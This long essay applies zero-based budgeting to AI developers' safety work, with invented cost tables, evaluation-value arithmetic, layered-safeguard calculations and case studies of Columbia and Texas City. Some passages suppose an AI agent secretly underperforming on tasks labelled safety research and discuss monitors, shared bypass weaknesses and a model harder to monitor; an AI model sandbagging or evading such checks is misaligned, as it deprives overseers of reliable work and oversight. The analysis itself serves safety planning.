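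Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also much rather label harmless work as capabilities than let work that speeds up AI progress pass as something else. They want a definition that still works when companies adjust or redescribe their activities to avoid the label, and that reasonable experts would largely agree on how to apply. They point out that calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would meet all these requirements but leave the company no room to move compute into safety.

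This rule and Anthropic's definition produce the same safety total for the instruction-following project, because both leave out the 100 mixed units. A single percentage like Anthropic's leaves the project somewhere in the other 94%, so a reader cannot tell how much mixed work there was. Dean and Larsen's disclosure adds the 100 units to the capabilities line, where an auditor can look them up. The two differ more on classifiers, which Anthropic leaves out of its estimate and Dean and Larsen list on a separate line.

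The "any positive effect" rule is also hard to apply. Interpretability researchers might build a tool for detecting deception in a model, and six months later engineers might use it to find out why a training run has stalled. When the researchers ran their jobs, nobody could have known that the work would benefit capabilities. Dean and Larsen soften the rule elsewhere by allowing non-capabilities research to have "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and they concede that the line is hard to define crisply. The company and its auditor would argue over how to classify the tool.

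### Relabelling

People will try to relabel work once its label affects what their team may do. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company facing a limit on capabilities work gains by describing some of that work as safety. A zero-based review would create the same incentive if safety packages were easier to get approved, or if the company wanted to show the public a large safety total. In the invented example, the company could rename instruction training "harm reduction" and raise its safety share from 6% to 16% without changing any of the work.

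Dean and Larsen expect this, and they warn that it can happen without anyone deliberately lying. One of their defences is to make the company pick perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects at random, weighted by the compute they use, and publish descriptions of them. If the invented company relabelled its 100 units, it would now count 160 units as safety, and about 19 of the 30 descriptions would be of relabelled work. Splitting that work into a hundred small projects would not hide it, because the chance of selection depends on compute. The defence still depends on readers who can recognise instruction training described as harm reduction.

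They also want companies to report safety spending through channels where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that developers must publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and later move to financial disclosures or new regulation. A chief executive who has to sign the figures is likely to ask more questions about them.

Even so, they think the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown by companies determined to evade it. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even with such companies. That might be tolerable for a cap on capabilities work, which takes up around two thirds of all compute in their example. But if the error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than the entire share for non-capabilities research. An audit could then be accurate enough to show that a company had slowed down but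 of little use for determining whether its safety research had grown.

The scheme has other drawbacks as a safety budget, most of which follow from its purpose. Its "non-capabilities" category includes more than safety work. Westover and Sheffield exempt narrow product development, so a company could double its non-capabilities research by building a better shopping assistant. They also treat activities that need little computation as negligible, which makes sense if the aim is to slow AI progress. A safety budget that did the same would leave out the people who investigate incidents or decide which dangers to test for, whose salaries may be a large expense even though their work uses almost no computing power.

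The strict rule could also distort the research. Managers at a company that wanted to report a high safety share would have a reason to avoid the most useful safety projects whenever those projects also improved the product. A budget reviewer can more easily give mixed work a separate total than decide whether to count it as safety. In the invented example, the developer would report 60 units of safety research, 100 of mixed work and 840 of the rest, so readers could see the mixed amount and argue about how to count it.

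### What the compute buys

Even a perfect classification of safety spending would measure only inputs. Anthropic's September figures also include some activity counts. According to IT之家, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Its other monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, and human reviewers see around 50 of them. These numbers show that the monitors are running. To decide whether the monitors deserve more money, a budget reviewer would also want to know how many dangerous actions they missed, and what the human reviewers would find if they read 500 transcripts instead of 50.

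Compute can also produce less safety research than the accounts suggest when AI agents do the work. International Business Times reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. In a hypothetical case, a developer's agent completes 30% of a set of coding tasks when a manager describes them as capabilities research, but only 20% of similar tasks described as safety research, and gives no sign that it is doing worse work.

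If each attempt at a task in this invented case uses the same amount of compute, a completed safety task takes 1.5 times as much compute as a completed capabilities task. The developer would have to raise its safety compute by 50% to make up the difference. If the gap appeared only in a newer model, the developer could lose part of the value of its safety spending by switching to that model.

If an AI agent did worse work when a task was described as safety research, and the gap was hidden, it would be much harder to budget for than an open refusal, which a manager could see and respond to by giving the work to someone else. A log of chip-hours would show the safety research going ahead as planned. To find the gap, the developer would have to give the agent the same kind of work, described as safety research and as something else, and compare the results.

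## Writing safety work as budget requests

AI developers could write decision packages for safety work in much the same way that federal agencies did for theirs. No developer has published a safety budget by activity, so the figures here belong to an invented one. It runs five safety activities. Each manager has worked out a minimum level and the cost of carrying on as before, and the safety director has ranked the increments between the two:

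| Activity | Minimum ($ million) | Current ($ million) | Increment ($ million) | Rank of increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | 8 | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| Capability evaluations | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Outside evaluators | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Misuse classifiers | 25 | 40 | 15 | 4 |
| Interpretability research | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 105 | 55 | |

The developer has $85 million to spend, $20 million less than its current activities cost. The director pays for all five minimums first, which takes $50 million, and then works down the list. Monitoring brings the total to $57 million, evaluations to $67 million, outside evaluators to $70 million and classifiers to $85 million. That uses the whole budget, so interpretability research falls from $25 million to its $5 million minimum.

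Under an incremental budget, the director would probably have cut everything by the same 19%. Interpretability would have kept $20.2 million, while classifiers would have lost $7.6 million and monitoring $2.9 million.

### Interpretability at the bottom of the list

The director may have chosen well. The monitors and classifiers guard models that are running now, and an even cut would have weakened all of them. Interpretability research might take years to produce a reliable tool, or might never produce one. A developer that expects trouble from its current models within months has good reason to fund working safeguards first.

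But a director who simply preferred quick results would have produced the same list. The other four managers can promise something countable by next year, such as agent actions checked, tests run or requests blocked. The interpretability manager can promise only to learn more about how models work. *An Evaluation of the Initial Year of Zero-Base Budgeting* reports that federal agencies had similar trouble in 1977 ranking activities that had no measurable output. If reviewers ask only what each activity will prevent in the coming year, slow research will lose every year.

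The director could test for this bias by ranking the increments twice, first by the harm they would prevent within one year and then within five. If interpretability comes last both times, the director doubts the research itself. If it rises to second place on the five-year list, the one-year horizon caused the cut.

The interpretability package should also include the cost of restarting the work. A county that stops printing pamphlets can resume within weeks, but a developer that lets most of its interpretability researchers go will lose them to other employers. A later director who wants the work back will have to recruit and train a new team, so a cut that saves money for one year could do damage that lasts several years.

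The outcome depends partly on the size of the increments. The interpretability manager asked for $20 million in one block, so the director could only accept or reject it. If the manager had offered an intermediate level of $12 million, and the classifier manager had split the $15 million increment into $8 million and $7 million, the director could have compared the last $7 million of classifier work with the first $7 million of extra research. Choosing the research would have left classifiers with $33 million and interpretability with $12 million, for the same total.

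### A package for one evaluation

The $20 million for capability evaluations would cover several tests, each with its own package. One test might estimate how much the developer's next model would help a person with no laboratory training make a dangerous virus. Researchers call this kind of help "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have the AI with people who have only the internet.

Enough prices are public to estimate the cost of such a package. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives figures for a large laboratory trial and for two biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Contracts for the UK's AI Security Institute provide more prices. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial (2025), a government purchasing office, hired a company to recruit people for the institute's studies and bought chemistry and biology tests under a contract titled *AISI ChemBio* (2025).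 The institute itself (AISI, 2025) lists a fund for tests by outsiders. For automated tests, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects costs from many published benchmarks.

| Work | Cost | What the money bought | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | $1.9 million | 153 novices over eight weeks | METR |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | A biology benchmark | METR |
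| Virology Capabilities Test | about $0.4 million | A virology benchmark | METR |
| UK chemistry and biology contract | £0.95 million | Questions, grading and expert comparisons | DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial |
| UK participant contract | £5 million | People for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people | DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial |
| UK evaluation fund | £2.3 million | Outside tests of dangerous capabilities, over five months | AISI |
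| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | about $40,000 | Nine models on nine automated tests, once each | Hugging Face |

A benchmark can cost more than putting 153 people in a laboratory for a summer. A developer can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but METR notes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, so this advantage is short-lived.

With these prices as a guide, the manager of the invented developer's biology tests might write this package:

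- **Purpose:** Find out whether the next model helps novices complete laboratory work, of the kind needed to make a virus, that they could not complete with the internet alone.
- **Decision it informs:** If the model raises the share of novices who finish by 15 percentage points or more, the developer will hold back the release until its safeguards block that help.
- **Consequence of no funding:** The developer will have to judge the danger from written tests. Models already beat most experts on these, so the tests can no longer rule the danger out.
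- **Minimum level, $1 million:** Commission a small set of new questions, and run a trial in which novices write a plan but do no laboratory work.
- **Intermediate level, $4.8 million:** Add two laboratory trials a year at $1.9 million each.
- **Current level, $10 million:** Enlarge the trials, add a group of novices with a human coach, and begin studying whether the model helps teams of experts.
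- **Alternatives:** Leave the work to outside evaluators, or share the trials with other developers.
- **Check after a year:** Did the results arrive before the release decision, and what did the developer do about them?

A busy reviewer would probably be drawn to the minimum level. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of that sort, run before Beam's release. The trial compared how much Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, and Beam was slightly safer by this measure. Reflection treats the result as one piece of evidence, because a written plan cannot show whether a novice has the hands-on skill to carry it out, can fix mistakes or can get the materials.

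Written and laboratory trials can also produce very different results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks. In one computer-based study of 57 novices, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The 153-person laboratory trial found no significant uplift on its main measure. A manager who skips the laboratory trial to save money may therefore get an alarming result on a less important question.

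*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the $1.9 million trial. Half of the novices had leading AI models with the safety classifiers off, and the other half had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it. Because only nine people finished, the trial could not measure the effect precisely, and the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. At growing cells, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, against 55% of those without it. A developer that wants to detect a doubling in the completion rate would need a larger trial, which the $10 million level pays for.

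The coached group serves instead to check whether the trial can detect help. An all-clear from any test for danger means little until someone knows how often the test catches real danger. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that evaluators should measure this on a model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. In a laboratory trial, a human expert could fill the same role by coaching novices. If those novices did no better than the others, the trial would probably miss help from an AI too.

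Timing may be a bigger obstacle than money. According to METR, setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes about two trials a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every model are reliable. This works if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, but not if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model, because nobody can recall them.

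Automated tests run faster, but a manager can easily cut the wrong expense. AISI has found that modest limits on computing make models look less capable than they are at hacking tasks. Configuration matters too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% on a set of unfamiliar games under one configuration and 99.9% under another, which cost about half as much. A package for an automated test should specify who will look for the best configuration and how long they will have.

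The cost also depends on the number of attempts. Hugging Face estimates that running the nine-model comparison eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Staff time adds to this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs that could in theory finish in a day but takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

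A reviewer looking for waste might also cut the most informative part of a test. The 3,069 runs in *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, cost $125,606. Failed runs accounted for 62% of that, and tasks that at most one model could solve accounted for more than half. In a test for dangerous abilities, failed runs are the evidence that a model cannot do something, and a stronger model would first stand out by solving tasks that no model had solved before.

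The package's alternatives could save money, but each has drawbacks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and not much time. A shared trial looks more promising. METR says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward, and it suggests that AI companies pool their contributions. Governments are also buying similar work. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports a €9.08 million EU tender for help in assessing AI risks, and *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the benchmarks and model assessments that one winner will deliver. A reviewer should ask whether the developer could share what it is about to pay for.

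### What the evaluation is worth

An evaluation prevents harm only when somebody acts on the result. The manager can estimate its value by asking which decisions it would change and what those changes would be worth. Suppose the developer will release the model unless the test raises an alarm, and the manager makes these assumptions:

- The model has a 2% chance of having the dangerous capability.
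- The test detects the capability 80% of the time when it is there, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is not.
- An alarm delays the release, which costs $200 million.
- Delaying a dangerous model avoids $2 billion of harm.
- The test costs $10 million.

A correct alarm is worth $1.8 billion, the harm avoided minus the cost of the delay. In millions of dollars:

- Correct alarms: 0.02 × 0.80 × 1,800 = 28.8
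- False alarms: 0.98 × 0.05 × 200 = 9.8
- Net value: 28.8 − 9.8 − 10 = 9.0

So the test is worth $9 million more than it costs. If the chance of the capability is only 0.5%, correct alarms are worth $7.2 million, false alarms cost just under $10 million, and the net value is about −$12.8 million. The test breaks even at a chance of about 1.4%. Few people could defend an estimate of 2% against one of 1%, so a manager who wants the money can choose an estimate that justifies the request. The $2 billion figure is even less reliable, since some losses are too uncertain to include in a calculation like this.

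A positive total can also hide a poor last step. Suppose the cheaper versions of the test detect the capability less often but raise just as many false alarms:

| Level | Cost ($ million) | Detection rate | Net value ($ million) | Added by this step ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1.0 | 40% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Intermediate | 4.8 | 65% | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Current | 10.0 | 80% | 9.0 | 0.2 |

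The last $5.2 million adds only $0.2 million of net value. A reviewer who saw only the $10 million request and its $9 million net value would approve it without noticing that the intermediate level is worth nearly as much. The larger trial could still be worth its cost if it reduced false alarms. A drop from 5% to 3% would add another $3.9 million. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. In this example, false alarms cost almost as much as the test.

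If no result would change the release, the developer has spent $10 million on a test that is worth nothing as a safeguard. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove more generally that an evaluation, however large or frequent, cannot reduce the expected loss when repairs cannot depend on what it finds. They conclude that nobody can judge an evaluation budget separately from the repair budget.

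Zhang and Esposito saw findings pile up in their own case study of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. The company that makes the agent had people score its recordings about every two weeks from March to August 2026. It updated the live agent only three times in that period, and no entry in its change log cited an evaluation finding. Zhang and Esposito think repairs were probably scarcer than information, though they admit that bundling many fixes into each update would produce the same pattern. The invented developer should therefore ask who would respond to an alarm. METR estimates that recent classifiers against weapons misuse took teams of engineers months to build. If the developer funds the biology test but has nobody to improve its classifiers, it can respond to an alarm only by delaying.

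The promise to act has to be believable as well. When the chance of danger is 0.5%, an alarm from this test raises it to only about 7%, because false alarms greatly outnumber correct ones. Delaying costs $200 million and releasing a dangerous model costs $2 billion, so delay makes sense only if the chance of danger is above 10%. A manager who did the arithmetic after an alarm would release the model anyway. The developer would then lose the $10 million it spent on the test, instead of the $12.8 million it would lose by obeying every alarm. If the starting chance is 2%, an alarm raises it to about 25%, and the developer has reason to delay.

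Developers do sometimes act on test results. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that preliminary results for its upcoming Astra model were so strong that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, a level above the one it had assigned to earlier models. It also set out steps in response. OpenAI had defined that level in advance, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

A test can be useful even if it doesn't stop anything. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the laboratory trial's results and each other's forecasts. That would help whoever fills in the 2% in next year's package, but the package should claim this benefit as research value, separately from any protection.

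### Safeguards that back each other up

The value of a safeguard also depends on which other safeguards the developer has. Suppose someone who wants dangerous help from a model must get past three layers: the model's training to refuse, a classifier that screens the conversation, and a monitor that can cut off the account in time. Each layer misses 10% of attempts, independently of the others. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attempts.

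Now three managers each write a package stating the consequence of not funding their own layer, assuming that the other two will stay. Without any one layer, the other two miss 1% of attempts instead of 0.1%, so each manager reports a loss of only 0.9 percentage points. A director could reasonably rank all three packages below the money line. Every attempt would then succeed, and the developer would lose 99.9 points of protection, although the losses reported in the three packages add up to only 2.7.

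Each manager in this example answered the question correctly, but the answers hold only if the director cuts one layer and keeps the others.

Real layers often share weaknesses. Suppose each layer still misses 10% of attempts, but 5% of attempts use a trick that gets past all three, such as a code that none of them recognises. If their other misses are independent, two layers together miss about 5.3% of attempts and three miss about 5.0%. The third layer removes only a quarter of a percentage point, and the full set lets through about 50 times as many attempts as it would if all misses were independent. If all three layers miss exactly the same attempts, two of them are redundant and the director should cut them.

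The same arithmetic shows where new money might do more good. If the developer replaced the third layer with one that missed half of all attempts but did not share the weakness, the total miss rate would fall from 5.0% to 2.6%. The replacement's own miss rate would be five times as high, but it would stop about ten times as many of the attempts that get past the other two layers.

Layers can also weaken together when the developer changes the model. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developer intends, whenever customers have GPT-6 Astra use tools. It called this monitoring an additional layer of protection and said it required significant compute. It also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A budget that reused last year's estimate of what monitoring catches would overvalue this year's monitoring.

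The available remedy is to budget linked safeguards as one package. Each funding level would cover a different combination of layers, and one manager would be responsible for the attempts that get through all of them. If three independent layers each stop 90% of the attempts that reach them, the first level stops 90% of all attempts, the second adds 9 percentage points and the third adds 0.9. These gains add up to 99.9%, so the director can see that the first layer is essential and the third may be a luxury. To estimate the weaknesses the layers share, the manager would have testers attack the whole set at once, then switch off each layer in turn and count the attempts that get through.

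Managers can hide unnecessary work inside a combined package, as some did in the organisations GAO studied. Listing the results with each layer switched off makes this harder. The developer should also combine only safeguards that protect against the same thing. The monitors that watch its internal agents and the classifiers that screen its customers may address largely unrelated risks, and one package for both would hide the choice between them.

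### What the director is really ranking by

These calculations assume that the director wants the most safety for each dollar. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, questions that premise. Redwood often uses a model in which a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. In such a company, better safety techniques and a larger safety budget both reduce risk, and ranking packages is a sensible way to decide how to spend the money.

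Redwood thinks the model fits two situations. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs but has to hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is close behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks but will make concessions up to a fixed total cost, and lets people who do care choose them. Staff who could threaten to quit might strike a bargain like that. They would know which measures were worth asking for and, as insiders, could see whether the company kept its word.

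The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to calm its critics will pay for whatever calms them most cheaply. Outside risk assessors must focus on what they can justify to their audience, and lawmakers must choose verifiable measures in advance. Redwood considers these cases plausibly more important than the simple bargain. It argues from incentives and offers no data on how developers have chosen, but the argument is hard to dismiss when applied to companies that face regulators, investors and worried employees at once.

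Monitoring and evaluations may come first on the invented director's list because they prevent the most harm per dollar, or because they produce reports that the company can show to a regulator, whereas a half-finished interpretability tool would persuade almost nobody. To check, a reviewer could ask the director to rank the increments again as if nobody outside the company would ever learn what it had funded. If outside evaluators then dropped to last place and interpretability rose, the first ranking was at least partly about appearances.

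Outside pressure can still get useful work funded. Redwood suggests putting more effort into techniques that work even if a company isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed, and it prefers safeguards that outsiders can test. For the classifier package, that would mean reporting the share of independent testers' attacks that got through instead of the number of requests blocked.

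## Who has to prove what

Someone has to decide whether to pay for a safety activity even when nobody can show whether it works. The burden of proof settles that decision, because the side that bears it loses if neither side proves its case. Under zero-based budgeting, the activity's manager bears the burden, and if the manager cannot justify the activity, the money goes elsewhere.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the dangerous system. If a developer had to make a safety case before releasing a model and could not, it would have to hold the model back.

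*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* works through a safety case for an AI assistant. A hypothetical developer has testers attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. It then models how many attackers that effort would deter, and argues that the remaining risk is low. Britain has a related rule for sites with major chemical hazards. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators there must submit a report on how they plan to prevent major accidents, and 105 inspectors visit high-hazard sites each year.

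Zero-based budgeting and safety cases can place opposite burdens of proof on the same work. In a zero-based budget, the manager of the $10 million biology test has to show that the test is worth the money. If the developer needs a safety case that relies on the test, the manager can easily justify it, because cutting it would delay the release, and the delay cost $200 million in the earlier example. But a safety case protects only the work it relies on, which excludes interpretability research that might produce a tool in five years but supports no release this year.

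### The objection to starting from zero

The argument against using a zero base for safety has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence that a safeguard works is often weak.
2. Under a zero base, an activity with weak evidence gets no money.
3. Wrongly dropping a safeguard can cost far more than wrongly keeping one.
4. So an unproved safeguard should stay, and a zero base sets the default the wrong way.

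A manager's evidence is weaker for some claims than for others. Evidence about a classifier's performance can be good, because testers can attack it a thousand times and count how many attacks get through, but nobody can count the disasters it prevented. New work is at a further disadvantage because it has no record.

It is less clear that an activity with weak evidence loses its funding. The federal instructions of 1977 did not require proof, and agencies ranked packages even without performance figures. Zero-based budgeting puts the burden of proof on those seeking money for an activity but doesn't specify how much proof is enough, which lawyers call the standard of proof. A director who accepts a plausible argument will cut little. Activities with weak evidence are at risk when money is short or the director wants numbers, as interpretability was in the invented portfolio.

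The claim about costs is easier to check with figures. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million a year. If it works, it reduces the developer's expected loss by $100 million a year, and if it does not, it achieves nothing. Wrongly keeping it wastes $4 million. Wrongly dropping it saves $4 million and loses $100 million, a net loss of $96 million. With *p* as the chance that it works, *L* as the loss it would avoid and *c* as its cost, the developer should keep it if:

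*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*

Here the safeguard is worth keeping if its chance of working is above 4%. A director who wants proof that it probably works is asking for a chance above 50%, and would drop a safeguard with a 20% chance even though keeping it is worth $16 million a year on average.

A safeguard against a small harm needs a higher chance of working to justify its cost. If this one could avoid only $5 million in harm, the developer should keep it only if it has more than an 80% chance of working. The premise about costs therefore fits a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons much better than it fits a routine check of a model's politeness.

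The argument about disasters also applies better to a choice between safety and other spending than to a choice between two safeguards, because it gives no reason to favour the older safeguard. If the $4 million could instead buy a new safeguard with a 30% chance of preventing an equally large loss, keeping the old one, with its 20% chance, would cost the developer an average of $10 million a year.

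So the conclusion holds for a safeguard against a very large loss when the money would otherwise leave the safety budget, but it does not justify funding every existing activity forever. Permanent funding protects rituals, such as a test that every new model passes and no longer informs any decision. It also leaves new teams competing for whatever money the old ones have not taken. The investigations of two well-known accidents found both a misplaced burden of proof and safety rituals that nobody had questioned for years.

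### Columbia

About a minute after the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

Engineers had spotted the foam strike the day after launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), they ran software that predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-protecting tiles. They discounted the result because the software usually overestimated damage. But they had estimated that the foam was about 6 inches across, and nobody had validated the software for debris larger than 2 inches.

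The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The board counted three requests for pictures during the 16-day flight, and none succeeded. Managers had seen foam strikes on earlier flights and did not believe foam could seriously damage the shuttle. They wanted proof of a danger before seeking pictures, which the board called "a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe".

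The engineers were stuck because they needed the pictures to prove the danger. *Probative Blindness*, a paper on accident theory, describes prevention as depending on people shifting from believing a situation is safe to believing it is unsafe. A manager who refuses to pay for new evidence until that shift happens makes the shift much less likely. An AI developer would do the same if it demanded signs that a model was dangerous before paying for the test that looks for them.

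The chair of the mission's management team gave another reason for being relaxed about the strike, which was that they could not do much about damage during the flight. This resembles the rule that an evaluation is worthless if no result would change a decision. The rule is sound, but it depends on knowing what decisions are available. After the accident, NASA studied for the board whether another shuttle could have rescued the crew, and judged a rescue challenging but feasible. A developer that rejects a test because "we would release the model anyway" should check that claim as carefully as the test.

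Managers refused the pictures because they thought they already knew the answer, and saving money does not seem to have been a motive. Money was mostly a background factor. The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed years of limited resources among the accident's organisational causes. In 2000 NASA presented Congress with a programme of safety upgrades for the shuttle, then rejected or deferred nearly all of them. Its safety offices were also funded by the programmes they oversaw, so a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy".

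The board's findings also support regular review. NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them because it could not redesign or replace them. More than 36% of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The accepted risks had become something like the base in a budget, justified in large part by past flights. After an earlier loss of foam, NASA justified flying again partly on the grounds that foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights. The chair of the management team called that rationale "lousy" in an email during the mission.

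If each waiver had expired unless an engineer justified it again, the burden of proof would have fallen on the people accepting the risk. A zero base therefore helps safety when applied to exceptions from safety rules, but not when applied to safety work.

Even then, someone has to read the justifications critically. The board quotes a 1988 review that found NASA's reasons for granting waivers "biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'". An AI safety case could easily have the same fault, because the company that writes it wants to release the model.

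### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack open to the air. A modern design would have sent it to a flare, which burns off escaping fuel safely.

The Chemical Safety Board found that years of cost-cutting by BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had left the Texas City refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. In 1999 BP told its businesses to cut their cash costs by at least 25% within about two years. The head of one refinery considered this unsafe and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City came close to the target. Its cuts included training courses, fire drills, inspection and maintenance staff.

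In late 2004, BP's refining executives ordered another 25% budget cut for 2005. The head of the Texas City refinery argued that its condition required more money, and won back less than half of the cut. He had to justify the refinery's safety and maintenance budget, but BP did not formally review whether the cut was safe. BP disputed that its budget cuts had harmed safety, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*.

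The open vent stack had stayed in place despite several chances to replace it. In 1993 Amoco declined to fund a $400 million project that would have removed all such stacks from the site. In 2002 engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve this one too. The refinery manager chose a smaller pipe to save $150,000. Connecting the unit would have cost more than $150,000, but the explosion caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

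Later that year, another team considered routing the stack's discharge to a flare. It rejected the option because there was no up-to-date study of the unit's relief valves, which budget cuts had delayed by at least a year. This is probably the closest parallel to the objection against a zero base, because the team rejected the safer design for lack of evidence that the company had put off gathering.

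Yet Texas City had plenty of safety activity. In 2004 it greatly expanded a programme in which workers watched each other for unsafe behaviour, and they reported 48,000 observations that year. The programme rarely covered the condition of the equipment. Consultants found that staff tended to "check the box" on safety procedures and then forget them. Before the explosion, workers ticked off startup steps they had not completed.

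Requiring fresh justification might have exposed these rituals, but a reviewer who relied on numbers could easily have made things worse. The refinery's recorded injury rate was a third of the industry average. The manager of the behaviour programme could have cited that rate as a result, along with the 48,000 observations, whereas the manager of the relief-valve study could only have explained what might go wrong.

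### How much two accidents can prove

The two investigations show that managers can put the burden of proof in the wrong place and that cost cuts can put a company in serious danger, but not how often either happens. Investigators start with a disaster, so they don't study refineries that cut costs by 25% and never had an explosion. They also know the outcome, so they notice warnings that were hard to pick out from many others at the time. At Texas City, so much had deteriorated over so many years that nobody can attribute the explosion to a single cut.

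Neither organisation was using zero-based budgeting. The dispute over Columbia was mainly about evidence during a flight. At Texas City, BP cut existing spending by a percentage, which is an incremental cut. To prepare a decision package, someone would have had to write down which work would stop at the lower level of spending. BP concluded in its own 2002 analysis that the earlier cuts were made without considering the refinery's particular maintenance needs. Texas City is therefore better evidence against cuts that nobody has to justify than against zero-based budgeting.

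### Rules that expire unless someone renews them

The US government has applied the zero-based default to regulations, including some that exist to prevent disasters. President Trump's order of 9 April 2025, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, directed ten energy and environmental agencies and sub-agencies to add an expiry date to regulations they had issued under listed laws. Existing rules would lapse by 30 September 2026 unless the agency extended them. An agency must first invite public comments on a rule's costs and benefits. It can then extend the rule if it finds this "warranted", for up to five years at a time and as often as it likes.

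The order treats safety rules the same as other rules. It covers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules under the Atomic Energy Act, the main US law on civilian nuclear power, and the commission's rules on nuclear waste. It also covers federal rules on surface mining and the rules of the bureau that oversees offshore drilling safety. If an agency does nothing about one of these rules, the rule expires and the agency may no longer enforce it.

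The order has broad exemptions, though. It does not apply to "regulatory permitting regimes authorized by statute". Reactor licensing probably qualifies, but it is unclear how many of the safety requirements attached to a licence are also exempt. The order also binds agencies only as far as existing law allows. US law generally requires an agency to invite comments and give reasons before repealing a rule, so opponents could challenge an automatic expiry in court.

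Another exemption lets the director of the Office of Management and Budget free a new rule from the expiry date if the rule reduces regulation overall. A rule that loosens safety requirements could then last indefinitely, without the renewal every five years that a rule tightening them would need.

The standard of proof is also uncertain. An agency could find an extension "warranted" because a rule is probably useful. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America's Energy Regulations* (2025), a summary released with the order, describes a stricter test, under which agencies will extend only rules that "affirmatively serve American interests". A rule of doubtful value would expire under that test.

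The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity and gas, issued a rule in 2025 to carry out the order, according to Ballotpedia's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled "Zero-Based Budgeting To Unleash American Energy"*. The commission used a fast procedure intended for rules that attract no serious objections. It remains unclear how far the other agencies complied, which safety rules expired in September 2026, and whether any court has ruled on the order.

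Supporters point to Idaho, which began a similar process in 2019. *Zero Is the Magic Number for Cutting Red Tape*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, reports that the state removed tens of thousands of restrictions. That shows the default is powerful, but not whether the state removed the right restrictions, since an obsolete licensing form and a useful safety limit count the same in the total.

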